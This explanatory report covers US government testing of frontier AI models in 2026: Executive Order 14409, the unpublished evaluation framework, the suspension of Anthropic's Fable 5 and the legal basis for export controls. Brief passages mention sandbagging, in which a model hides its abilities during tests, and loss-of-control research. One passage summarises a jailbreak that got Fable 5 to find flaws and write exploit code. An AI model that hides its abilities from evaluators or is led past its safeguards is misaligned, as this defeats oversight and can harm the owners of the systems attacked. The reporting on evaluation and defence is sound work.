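# Public disclosure of government AI evaluation criteria and legislative oversight of executive AI regulation

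## What is in a government's framework for evaluating AI models?

Governments now test the most capable AI models, often before their public release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit in the Commerce Department, does much of this testing. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross a classified threshold for review before release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government.

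A testing body's evaluation framework is the full set of rules for which models to test, how to test them, who tests them, and what consequences follow. Governments publish some parts of their frameworks online and classify others. The United States has not published the document that carries out the 2026 order.

### Why governments test frontier models

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The term currently covers large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and code. They can answer questions, write software and, with access to tools, carry out long tasks on their own.

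AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks improved quickly in 2026. In April, UK AISI had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network with weak defences. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. By July, four publicly released closed models had also completed the attack, and a Chinese model, Kimi K3, did so in one of ten attempts. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended network, with no planted way in, on every completed run.

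Cyberattack is one of three dangers that dominate government testing. It is awkward to regulate because a model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, takes this point from the International AI Safety Report 2026 and adds that limits on harmful use can also slow defensive work.

One worry is that a model could help a person without specialist training make a biological or chemical weapon. Evaluators can test for this with human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with the model to what they achieve without it, for instance using an ordinary internet search. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* proposed rigorous uplift studies to estimate how much a model adds to a bad actor's abilities.

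Loss of control is the least settled of the three. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes it as a hypothetical situation in which an AI system operates beyond anyone's control. Nobody can test for that directly, so evaluators look for abilities a system would need first. UK AISI has built a benchmark for early signs of self-replication and experimented with ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

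### How a test runs

Testing begins when the developer gives evaluators a copy of the model or a connection to it, often before release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that houses CAISI. Developers frequently supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, and evaluators learn little from a refusal about what the model could do.

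Next, the evaluators write down what they want to know. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends defining the ability under test precisely, including its limits, before anyone chooses the tasks. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. For example, "skill at hacking" would be too loose a definition, but an evaluator can measure the "ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack".

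The tasks usually come as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each task or question is called a test item. In capture-the-flag exercises, a common kind of cyber benchmark, the model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must chain many steps together in a simulated network. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI used both a benchmark and a range for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The benchmark was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task involves a real flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the score rises as the model progresses from triggering the flaw to taking over the program.

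Before the scored run, evaluators adjust instructions and settings until the model performs as well as the purpose of the test requires, a process called capability elicitation. These adjustments may fit only the particular questions used to make them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore suggests splitting the test items into three groups: two to five items for first experiments, about 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent that nobody looks at until the final run.

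The budget for a test can also affect a model's score. Models process text in small units called tokens, and more tokens give them more time to reason and try again. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models solved the range whenever a run finished, but they might have received very different scores under a twenty-hour cap.

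Scoring involves choices. A program can check whether the model found the flag. For open-ended answers, evaluators write a rubric setting out what an answer needs for each mark, and often have another language model apply it, with human graders checking a sample. They also have to decide how to combine the results of repeated attempts. If a model has a one in ten chance of solving a task on each independent try, its average success rate is 10 per cent. But if the rule counts the task as solved when any of ten tries succeeds, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A pass mark therefore means little to a reader who does not know the counting rule.

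The last and least mechanical step is to judge what the results mean outside the test. From the April result, UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks, but it declined to say the same of well-defended ones. Zero Energy only partly closed that gap, because the range had automated protection but no security staff to respond, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Competent officials could read these results and disagree about whether to delay a release, unless someone had written down beforehand what result would justify delay.

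### The eight parts of a framework

An evaluation framework has eight parts. The table illustrates them with Harbour-60, an invented benchmark that a fictional agency uses to test whether a model can break into a seaport's computer systems.

| Part | What it settles | Harbour-60 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope threshold | Which models the agency tests | Any model that solves 30 of 40 public screening exercises |
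| Description of what is measured | The ability under test and the kinds of task | Taking over a port's control network from one office computer, without human help |
| Test items | The individual tasks and their answers | The 60 simulated ports, with the weaknesses in each |
| Pass or concern criteria | Which results count as acceptable or worrying | Concern if the model takes over 15 or more ports, with ten attempts at each and one success enough |
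| Procedure and deadlines | The order of steps, the test conditions and the time limits | The developer supplies the model 30 days before release; the agency answers within 20 days; the developer may ask for one retest |
| Who takes part and who gets early access | The testers, and any outside organisations that may use the model first | Agency staff run the test; ten port operators get the model two weeks early to repair their systems |
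| Results | The scores and the judgement on a particular model | The model took over 22 ports, so the agency records a concern |
| Legal authority | The source of the power to test, delay or restrict | A law that lets the agency delay a release by 60 days |

A scope threshold can be based on several kinds of measure. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), written for a law firm's clients, points out that earlier federal policy used the amount of computing power behind a model, whereas the 2026 order uses a non-public benchmark. A developer can calculate computing power from its own records, but it can't work out its score on a benchmark it has never seen.

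Strictly, the evaluation criteria are the scope threshold and the pass or concern criteria, since they decide whether a model is covered and how an agency judges its results. In public debate, however, "publish the criteria" can mean publishing any of the framework's eight parts. The maker of a model that might fall under Harbour-60 wants the scope threshold and the deadlines to plan a release. An outside scientist wants the description and the concern criteria to check whether 15 ports is a sensible cutoff. Port operators left off the early-access list will ask who chose the ten on it. A newspaper wants the results. A lawyer for a company whose release the agency has delayed first wants to see the legal authority.

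An official may interpret all of these as a request for the 60 simulated ports and refuse, because a developer could train its model on them. That is a serious reason to withhold the test items, but it doesn't apply to the legal authority and hardly applies to the deadlines.

Organisations already publish some parts of a framework without the rest. The Kimi K3 assessment gave descriptions and results, using both private and public benchmarks. It compared the model with its rivals but set no score at which either government would act. OpenAI's safety policy, by contrast, does include a concern criterion, which can be read without seeing any test items. Under that criterion, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity is to be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. NIST runs a testing programme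 on hidden data, but it disclosed in public answers which type of model it would test first, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported. Such cases are the practical basis for tiered disclosure, in which a government publishes some parts, shows others only to cleared overseers and withholds the rest.

### Statutes, rules, guidance, orders and agreements

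A framework's legal authority affects whether a developer can refuse a test and whether the government must publish anything about it. American frameworks can be based on five kinds of legal instrument.

A statute is a law passed by Congress. It binds companies and agencies, its text is public, and only another statute can amend it. Congress may hold hearings on a bill but does not have to offer a formal public comment period.

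Congress often leaves the detail to an agency, which then writes a rule, or regulation. A valid rule binds people as firmly as a statute does. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the agency to consult the public when it writes one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, the agency first publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It takes comments, typically for at least 30 days, and reviews them. It then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and its responses to the comments, and in most cases waits at least 30 more days before the rule takes effect. To amend or repeal the rule, the agency must go through the same steps again.

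One of the exceptions to the notice and comment requirements matters a good deal for AI. The *Administrative Procedure Act* exempts rulemaking to the extent that it involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". If a testing rule falls under this exemption, the agency may skip the notice and the comment period.

Guidance is weaker. *Guidance in the Rulemaking Process* (2014), a report for ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure, defines it as nonbinding statements of interpretation, policy and advice. Agencies generally have to make their statements of general policy available to the public, but they need not invite comment first, though some do. In January 2026, for example, CAISI opened a 60-day comment period on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft voluntary guide to benchmark testing. The ACUS report also records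 a long-standing worry that agencies use guidance to avoid the comment process. Companies that depend on an agency's goodwill may treat its advice as mandatory.

An executive order is a direction from the president to agencies. It normally appears in the Federal Register after the president signs it, and no law requires a comment period. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, came out three days after the signature. Under its standard closing clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer could not sue on the order alone if an agency failed to follow it. Orders are also easy to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that a previous order on AI safety, signed in October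 2023, lasted until a new president rescinded it on 20 January 2025.

A voluntary agreement binds only those who sign it, and often loosely. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes CAISI's arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding. The two sides can renegotiate the terms in private, as they did before May 2026, and no general rule requires them to publish the text or consult anyone. The Congressional Research Service observed that the earlier agreements with these two companies provided no public transparency about testing and left out other frontier developers.

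A single framework can combine several of these instruments. An order may direct an agency to offer agreements, guidance may describe the tests, and a statute on another subject may give the government the power to stop a release. A developer that declines could therefore still face consequences, even if one of the documents is labeled "voluntary". Any such framework also raises the questions of who may see its rules and who may change them.

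## What did the United States build in 2026, and which parts are secret?

The American review system consists of a public executive order and a framework that the White House has shown only to invited companies. While officials were still writing the framework, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another, without publishing a standard for either decision.

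### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order allows the government up to 30 days with each model. An earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, would have given it 90 days, Tom's Hardware reported.

Section 3 of the order sets the rules on model review and gives agencies 60 days to carry them out. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, lead the work. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI was already testing unreleased models.

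Section 3(a) is about which models the government reviews. The agencies must build a classified process for benchmarking "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, who heads the White House office for cyber policy (ONCD), and several other officials. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see them. The clause does not provide for testing whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

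Under the voluntary framework described in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against theft by insiders. The developer can also work with the government to choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

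In the order's text as printed in the Federal Register, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners". Press reports often describe them as the period before public release, but public release may come later, and the order does not limit how long the trusted-partner stage can last.

Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any authority that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export controls against a model, and it did ten days after the signing.

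Section 2(d) sets up a separate AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the ones people find and help distribute fixes. The clearinghouse does not judge AI models. Companies take part voluntarily, and Anthropic promised at the end of June to join.

### The halt to CAISI's publications

In the week after the signing, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, attributes this account to unnamed people. They also described a dispute over responsibilities, in which some officials thought the order had given a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman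 replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

CAISI (2026) soon published again, releasing an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July. The assessment found that the model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released seven months earlier, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI followed later that month. Both models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters. The assessments were useful to people deciding whether to trust those models, but they revealed nothing about how the government judges an American model before release.

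In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to study both. CAISI has continued to issue guidance. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

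### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government also did not publish its legal basis for the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law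 professor Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that the Commerce Department was most likely relying on its export control regulations, and that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code.

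David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a very different account, according to Rozenshtein's summary. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable, and said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and had turned to export controls only when it refused. Each side had reasons to tell the story its own way. The underlying question was how serious a jailbreak has to be before the government acts, and no published standard answered it.

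Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, by the company's own measurement. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, although Mythos 5 still went only to approved organisations. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The commitments Anthropic lists include expanded early access for government testers, staff to work alongside them and computing power for government research. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as writing that the government had worked with Anthropic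 to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Anthropic has since proposed a scale that would score jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. With a cutoff score, a scale like this could serve as a concern criterion, which the framework lacked in June.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models but gave them only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the government had requested the limit and that OpenAI had told officials who the partners were. The newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that there were around 20 partner organisations, all approved by the government.

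Officials approved customers case by case, according to a report by The Information relayed in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The request followed concerns at ONCD and the White House science office. Neither office published criteria for customers or for the model. OpenAI's own safety policy offers no explanation, since the company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, was below the policy's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

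The limited release lasted 13 days. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had told OpenAI it could release the models widely, and the company did so on 9 July.

### The framework and the meeting of 4 August

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to a White House official who gave CBS News no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August the White House held a staff-level meeting with industry to go through the document. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The same day, three unnamed sources told Axios that the administration would not publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

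The order classifies the benchmarking process, and with it the threshold, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. A White House official acknowledged the difference in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Disclosing the threshold would therefore take a decision about classified information. Officials chose to withhold the framework and could publish it at any time.

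The White House did not let even the invited firms keep a copy of the framework. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), it shared a draft and industry sent back edits. Officials then presented the final text but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Semafor had reported on the morning of the meeting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports can be right if the draft went to other firms or left those details out. In September, Axios reported that participants were essentially relying on memory.

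### What unnamed sources have said about its contents

Everything publicly known about the text comes from anonymous sources. Several outlets agree on the main points, but only a handful of companies were involved, so different reporters may have relied on the same few people.

The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Its sources said that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. In September, one of Axios' sources described the definition as the government telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports the same definition, citing a person familiar with the briefing. The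 reports do not explain how this loose wording fits with the classified threshold that the order requires.

During the 30-day review, a submitted model would stay in a high-security environment that kept detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop or reduce their use of the model while officials examined it. If so, the review would disrupt AI companies' work, because they use unreleased models in it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were close to launch, and people from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

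The same sources said that the framework excludes open-weight models and states that it should not be read as restricting them after release. Unnamed sources in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) added that officials could include them later. The framework therefore leaves out the Chinese models that CAISI assessed in July. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), argued that a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for those models. American developers of open models worry that customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

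The table shows what the public could learn about each part of the framework by early December 2026. The middle column relies entirely on unnamed sources.

| Part | Public | Leaked | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope threshold | The NSA director decides, using a classified threshold for cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | The threshold itself and the meaning of the leaked terms |
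| Description of what is measured | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | Nothing more | The kinds of task, and whether reviewers also test for other dangers |
| Test items | Nothing | Nothing | All of them |
| Pass or concern criteria | Nothing | Nothing | Which results would lead officials to ask for a delay or a limited release |
| Procedure and deadlines | Up to 30 days of government access | Secure storage, access logs, limits on employees' use, models close to launch | How a firm starts a review and when officials must answer |
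| Who takes part and who gets early access | The lead agencies; developers and the government choose partners together | Reviewers come from several offices | The partners' names, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| Results | Only what a company chooses to disclose | Nothing | Scores and judgements on the models that officials have reviewed |
| Legal authority | The order, with its disclaimer of licensing | Nothing | Whether the framework attaches any consequence to declining a review |

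Officials have a clear security reason to hide the test items and the threshold, but it is harder to see one for not telling companies how to start a review. Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers and who may read it as open questions.

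### Who runs the reviews now

The White House forced out one CAISI director in April 2026, days after he started, and the next resigned in July. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. An executive order of 29 September told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

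The centre's staff appear to be moving closer to the president. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) feared that politics or the industry's wishes could influence the centre's findings. Others thought the centre might gain prominence and money. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

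On 4 October, Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its report on risks and opportunities has a 120-day deadline, which falls in early February 2027. The government has not announced any transfer of the Executive Order 14409 reviews to the force. Formally, the NSA director still decides which models are covered.

The White House also added a lighter arrangement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes promises of internal controls, audits and board oversight, which the president called "self-policing". Members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates, which Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each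 company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and will aim to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The companies choose these auditors, so the Accord does not replace a government test.

### Is the system de facto licensing?

A licensing system is de facto if it is voluntary in law but firms cannot in practice refuse to take part. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the longest case that the United States now has one. It argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every other developer, and that officials now decide when companies may release their models. The claim also has support on the right. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was concocting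 a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The events of June and July support them. The government was then doing much of what a licensing office does. By Sacks's account, Anthropic turned down a request and lost the use of its two newest models for 19 days. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI accepted a request to limit its own launch. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described this as voluntary, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called it "bad news." OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. It waited for the administration's approval before the wide launch, and Lutnick used the word "approve" about Fable 5.

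The order creates no mandatory licence, and Just Security argued that courts would immediately block any attempt to impose one without a statute. That limits what the administration can formally require, but it offers less protection to a company with a finished product, which may lose more from weeks of delay than from agreeing to an informal request.

The Anthropic case is also limited evidence about pre-release review, because it does not show what would happen to a firm that declined one. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The model was already on sale when the letter came, and the controls followed a dispute over a jailbreak.

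Evidence from the period since August is thin. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that OpenAI submitted its Astra model and that Altman called the process "productive". OpenAI released Astra even though it was the first model to reach the highest cybersecurity level in the company's own policy. The system can therefore let very capable models through, but nobody outside it can say why officials limited GPT-5.6, which scored lower on the same policy. Altman's praise is weak evidence, because OpenAI will need the government's goodwill for its next model and has little reason to complain. One of Axios' sources said that firms take part to stay in the government's "good graces".

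The administration relies on the order's wording and has said little else. When Axios asked about the unanswered questions in September, a White House official replied that the administration was still working with industry to carry out the framework. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June and early July. The term does not fit developers of open-weight or less advanced models, who appear to be outside the framework. Among the few companies with closed frontier models, the best evidence against the claim would be one that declined a review and still launched on schedule without trouble. No such case is publicly known, but neither the companies nor the government has to disclose who took part.

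## By what legal authority does the executive restrict AI models?

No American statute expressly authorizes the executive to review AI models before release. Officials have relied instead on voluntary agreements, export controls, supply-chain law and the government's position as a customer. Courts can examine some of these much more closely than others.

| Power | What officials can do to an AI company | What a court can review |
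|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Test a model early; ask the company to delay or limit a launch | Very little, because the company agreed |
| Export control | Require a licence before foreigners receive a model or, on a disputed reading, use it | Mainly whether officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution |
| Supply-chain designation | Remove the company's products from government systems and from contractors' work for the government | Whether the company fits the legal definition, whether officials followed the procedure, and constitutional claims |
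| Purchasing | Refuse to buy unless the company accepts the government's terms | Mainly whether officials punished the company unlawfully; agencies may choose their suppliers |

### Voluntary agreements

An agency needs little legal authority when a developer voluntarily submits a model for testing or agrees to a smaller launch. But Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), a legal briefing for businesses, describes the review under Executive Order 14409 as voluntary but backed by the threat of export controls. Six days after the order was signed, Heath argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that it relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

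### Export control by letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which are public. Under Part 744, BIS can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The company is already subject to the regulations, so the new requirement applies as soon as BIS informs it, and it can face penalties if it goes ahead without a licence. Rozenshtein pointed out that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

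The letter that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June was of this kind. Bloomberg obtained and published it four days later, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two provisions that Commerce cited. One is a regulation that covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The other, a section of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Yet the letter restricted access for foreign nationals of every country, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses concerned it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register.

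Commerce could act this way because Congress exempted export control from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821). With narrow exceptions, Commerce does not have to give notice of a rule or take comments on it, and a company cannot use the Act's ordinary route to ask a court to set aside an arbitrary decision. The exemption does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to agency records, subject to nine exceptions.

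Section 4821 also requires the president to notify one committee in each chamber of Congress before amending the export regulations. A letter to one company applies the regulations without amending them, so BIS can probably send such a letter without notifying either committee.

A company can still ask a court to rule that officials exceeded their authority under the 2018 Act or violated the Constitution. It would have to win on one of those grounds, without the easier argument that the decision was poorly reasoned.

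### Is using a model an export?

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights (its trained parameters). But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, because they only send prompts to the developer's servers and get answers back. A control on the weights alone would affect few people besides the developer's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that those employees might include researchers needed to fix the security problem.

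Commerce went further and restricted use of the models. It relied on the "deemed export" rule to cover foreigners in the country. Under that rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether answering a prompt "releases" a model. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

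Commerce would probably reply that access to a model gives away part of the technology because it allows distillation, in which someone sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule covers a program's source code but not the version a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from that version.

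Rozenshtein suggested another basis for the order. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer could be controlled if it helped someone build a cyber weapon. This theory avoids the problem of release, since the user clearly receives the answer. However, Commerce's letter named the two models and did not identify any type of answer or controlled item, so the theory would better support a narrow order against dangerous outputs.

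The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The vote is only modest evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The wording of the regulations and BIS's past explanations are stronger evidence, and both favour the view that Commerce overreached when it restricted ordinary use.

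No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes software for litigators and was building with Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the directive exceeded the executive's powers under both the 2018 Act and the emergency economic powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the directive during the case. The government withdrew the directive a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. In August, its chief executive swore that the government had never disclosed its criteria for suspending or restoring the models (*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, 2026).

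### Purchasing and supply-chain designations

As a customer, the government can ask for terms it could not impose by regulation. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI service contracts, which prevents suppliers from forbidding any legal use of their models. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

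A company that refuses such terms normally loses only the sale. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it under two statutes with different definitions and different procedures for challenging a designation in court.

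Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Anthropic challenged its designation under this section in the California court. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, covers the risk that "any person" may do these things or "otherwise manipulate" a product. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explained that a company has 60 days to contest a designation under the 2018 law, and that its petition goes directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

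On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the section 3252 designation. She ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing before they acted. She also found that the company did not meet the statutory definition. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials had written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could access its model once the Pentagon had installed it, which the government no longer defended. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

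The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's section 4713 designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive is irrelevant. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that this reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) adds that a software company might be designated just because it can send out updates.

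The courts read the two statutes differently because the wording differs, but that does not explain why they disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit saw only a dispute over a contract term. Lin also required a hearing before the government acted, while the D.C. Circuit accepted one afterwards because officials had a legitimate need to act quickly.

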